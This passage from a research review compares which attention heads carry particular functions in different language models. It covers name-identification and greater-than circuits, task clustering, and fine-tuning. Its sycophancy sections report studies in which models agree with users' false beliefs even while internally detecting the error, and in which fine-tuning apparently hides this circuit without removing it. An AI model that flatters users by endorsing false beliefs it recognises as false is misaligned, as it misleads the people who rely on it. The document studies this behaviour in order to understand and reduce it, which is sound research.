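The group of heads whose removal did the most damage was different in each model. Xu concludes that models from different families can depend on heads of different types and in different positions for the same task. Three other tasks gave similarly uneven results. Removing five heads chosen for the greater-than task lowered accuracy by 69 points in Pythia, 5 in OLMoE and 1 in OLMo.

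Some of the difference on IOI comes from the metric. OLMoE scored the right name above the wrong one on 99.6% of prompts, but on about 41% of prompts it scored some other word above both names. A change that only makes names more likely can therefore raise its accuracy, which may explain the 26-point gain. Removing its S-inhibition heads hardly affected accuracy but lowered the logit difference from 3.95 to 0.95. These heads therefore contributed in all three models, as they do in GPT-2 small.

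Attention patterns also don't reliably identify a head's role. The five heads in Pythia may have included negative name movers, which have the same attention pattern as name movers. That would explain why accuracy rose without those five heads. When Xu removed them together with the S-inhibition heads, accuracy fell by 53 points and Pythia scored the wrong name higher on average.

### Sycophancy in twelve models

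Sycophancy, here a model's agreement with a user's false belief, is a harder case because researchers have located it by several methods. Pandey (2026) argues in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* that the same heads carry a signal that a statement is false, both when the model judges the statement and when it responds to a user who believes it.

In the sycophancy prompts, the user states a right or wrong answer to a trivia question and asks, "Am I correct?" In the other prompts, the model has to say whether a statement is true. For each task, Pandey scores a head by how much its average output differs between the false and true versions:

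$$w_h = \lVert \bar h_{\text{false}} - \bar h_{\text{true}} \rVert .$$

For a model with $N$ heads, Pandey takes the top $\sqrt N$ for each task and counts how many are on both lists. Two random lists of this length would share about one head. In Gemma-2-2B, the lists shared 13 of 15 heads. Across twelve models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters, the shared fraction ranged from 40% to 87%, with a median of 67%. In the eight models where Pandey shuffled heads within each layer, depth alone couldn't explain the overlap.

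These are the same heads *for two tasks within one model*. The recurring feature across models is this sharing, and the positions differ.

Zeroing the 13 shared heads in Gemma-2-2B raised sycophancy from 28% to 81%, while accuracy on true-or-false questions went from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model avoid agreeing with false beliefs without being necessary for judging whether statements are true. Accuracy in Qwen3-8B also stayed the same, but at 50%, which is what guessing would give.

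The pattern is less uniform than the overlap suggests. Zeroing the shared heads in Qwen3-8B, which had agreed with every false belief, *lowered* sycophancy by 61 points. Both tasks also compare false statements with true ones, so any head that responds to falsehood will rank highly in both. When Pandey replaced the true-or-false task with one that didn't involve judging correctness, the overlap in Gemma-2-2B fell from 13 heads to 5. In Llama-3.1-8B, activation patching gave lists of 15 heads that shared only three, which is more than chance but far less than the 21 of 32 from the output score.

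### Where three studies place sycophancy

| Study | What the user does | What the researchers look for | Where they find it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandey | States a belief and asks if it is right | Heads that respond to a false belief | A small set of heads, in layers 50 to 79 of Qwen2.5-72B |
| Genadi and colleagues | Doubts the model's correct answer | Heads whose output predicts that the model will give way | A few heads in the middle layers |
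| Wang and colleagues (AAAI) | States a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question | The layer where the preferred answer changes | Around layer 19 of 32 in Llama-3.1-8B |

In *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Gemma-3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B. After the model answered correctly, the user replied, "I don't think that's right, are you sure?", and the probes predicted whether the model would change its answer. A probe on Gemma's residual stream at one layer was 99.6% accurate, so the information was not confined to heads.

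The case for heads comes from steering, which adds a multiple of the probe's direction to the activations. This is how often the models abandoned a correct answer:

| Where the researchers steered | Gemma-3-4B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 40.7% | 51.7% |
| Selected heads | 34.4% | 25.0% |
| MLPs | 43.9% | 44.4% |
| Residual stream | 41.2% | 44.2% |
| Heads, in a random direction | 45.1% | 42.7% |

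Steering attention heads worked best in both models, but the gain in Gemma was small. These results show where the behaviour is easiest to control, which may not be where it originates.

Genadi and colleagues also compared these heads with the ones that best reveal whether an answer is true. The two top-32 lists shared only 32% of their heads, and the two probe directions within a head had an average cosine similarity of −0.22. They concluded that truthfulness and resistance to pressure are largely separate. Pandey found much more overlap and an average cosine similarity of 0.81 for the top heads in Gemma-2-2B.

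The studies label their examples differently, which explains this disagreement better than prompt format does. Pandey compares false beliefs with true ones, regardless of how the model replies. Genadi and colleagues use examples where the model's first answer is correct, and compare dialogues where it later abandons that answer with those where it doesn't. The heads that detect an error may not be the ones that determine how the model responds to it. Pandey attributes the disagreement partly to prompt format, saying that the twelve-model study used the same templates for both tasks, but one template states a user's belief and the other asks whether a claim is true.

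Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Truth Is Overridden*, examined whole layers rather than individual heads. They applied the unembedding matrix to the residual stream after each layer to see which answer it favoured. In Llama-3.1-8B, it began to favour the user's wrong answer around layer 19. The shift could still have begun earlier, because a middle-layer head can write a signal that only later layers turn into an answer. They also replaced the activations at layer 32 with those from a prompt without the user's opinion, which reduced sycophancy by 36%. Since layer 32 is the model's last, this test shows that the shift is present there but doesn't show where it began.

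The studies come closest to conflicting on whether the model first arrives at the right answer. Wang and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-8B never developed a strong preference for the right answer once the user had stated an opinion, whereas Pandey describes models that detect the user's error and agree anyway. Both can be true, because a model can detect that the user is wrong without favouring any particular answer. The process may also differ between models. In Pandey's layer-by-layer analysis, the difference between resisting and agreeing peaked before the final layer in Gemma-2-2B and Mistral-7B, but not in Llama-3.1-70B.

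### The same organisation with different heads

Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Cognitive Mirrors*, used probes to find the heads for eight functions, including retrieval, factual recall and calculation, in six models from the Llama, Qwen and Yi families. In every model, each function depended on relatively few heads. They report that the heads were arranged similarly by depth across the models, with retrieval heads mostly in the middle layers and calculation heads in higher layers.

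Suppressing the selected heads usually changed the model's answers more than suppressing random ones. In Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads left only 8% of retrieval answers close to the original, compared with 85% for random heads. But in Llama-3.2-3B, suppressing the calculation heads changed fewer calculation answers than suppressing random heads. The functions also weren't always separate: in Llama-3.1-8B, suppressing the retrieval heads disrupted factual recall slightly more than suppressing the recall heads did.

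Researchers can also compare how models group tasks without matching any heads. Two models can group tasks in the same way even if their heads are completely different. Hu and Ramachandran (2026), in *The Structure of Quantization Damage in LLMs*, ran nine models with up to 8 billion parameters on 22 tasks. For each task, they recorded a profile of how far every head's activity differed from its average over all the tasks. They then clustered the tasks separately in each model by the cosine similarity of these profiles.

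Five groups recurred:

- formal and structured tasks, such as matching brackets;
- completing short passages;
- reading comprehension;
- factual retrieval;
- multiple-choice selection.

The strongest division was into two groups, formal tasks and everything else, and it was the same in all nine models. Dividing the tasks into five groups had the second-best silhouette score, but Hu and Ramachandran preferred it because it was the finest division that stayed stable. A few tasks changed groups between models, including one set of commonsense questions that was grouped with seven different sets of tasks across the nine models.

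The result shows that the models treat similar tasks similarly, but the similarity could come from the prompts. For example, multiple-choice questions share a format, and heads that respond to the format would put them in the same group. Hu and Ramachandran didn't remove heads to test whether the tasks in a group depend on the same heads.

Their main experiment is a reason for caution. They reduced the precision of the models' weights and measured how much each task's head profile changed. The change seemed to predict the loss of accuracy ($r = 0.38$), but the correlation fell to 0.05 once they controlled for the model and the type of task.

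### Fine-tuning and scale

Head numbers can be compared directly between a model and its fine-tuned version because fine-tuning starts from the original model's weights. Xu followed a 124-million-parameter GPT-2-style model as its training switched from one collection of English web text to another. The same five heads, 7.4, 8.5, 8.6, 8.8 and 8.10, passed the induction threshold before the switch and at the end of training. This is a weak test of whether heads keep their roles, because the second phase was short, at about half a billion tokens, and the two collections were similar.

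Pandey compared Llama-3.1-70B with Llama-3.3-70B, which has the same base weights but different later training. Sycophancy fell from 39% to 3.5%, while the number of heads shared between the two tasks fell only from 57 to 51 out of 72. Pandey concludes that the training hid the circuit without removing it. But each count compares the two tasks within one version, so the counts show that the tasks still share heads, not how many of the 51 heads were among the original 57. The same limitation applies to a comparison of Mistral-7B with its fine-tuned version Zephyr, where the correlation between the two tasks' head scores went from 0.846 to 0.848.

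Pandey also trained two models to be less sycophantic. Their sycophancy rate fell from 28% to 2% in Mistral-7B and from 52% to 28% in Gemma-2-2B. A probe trained to detect a user's false belief could still identify false statements almost as well as before, so the information was still present after the behaviour changed.

The effect of scale is less clear. Replacing the shared heads' outputs with averages significantly changed sycophancy in Gemma models with up to 27 billion parameters. In Llama-3.1-70B, the same ablation raised sycophancy by 3.5 points, with a confidence interval from −10 to +17. Pandey suggests that larger models have more redundant pathways. This is plausible, but the apparent loss of influence at 70 billion parameters may also depend partly on the type of ablation and the metric. Zeroing the shared heads in Llama-3.3-70B moved the logit difference by 4.60, compared with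 0.17 for random heads with output weights of similar size.
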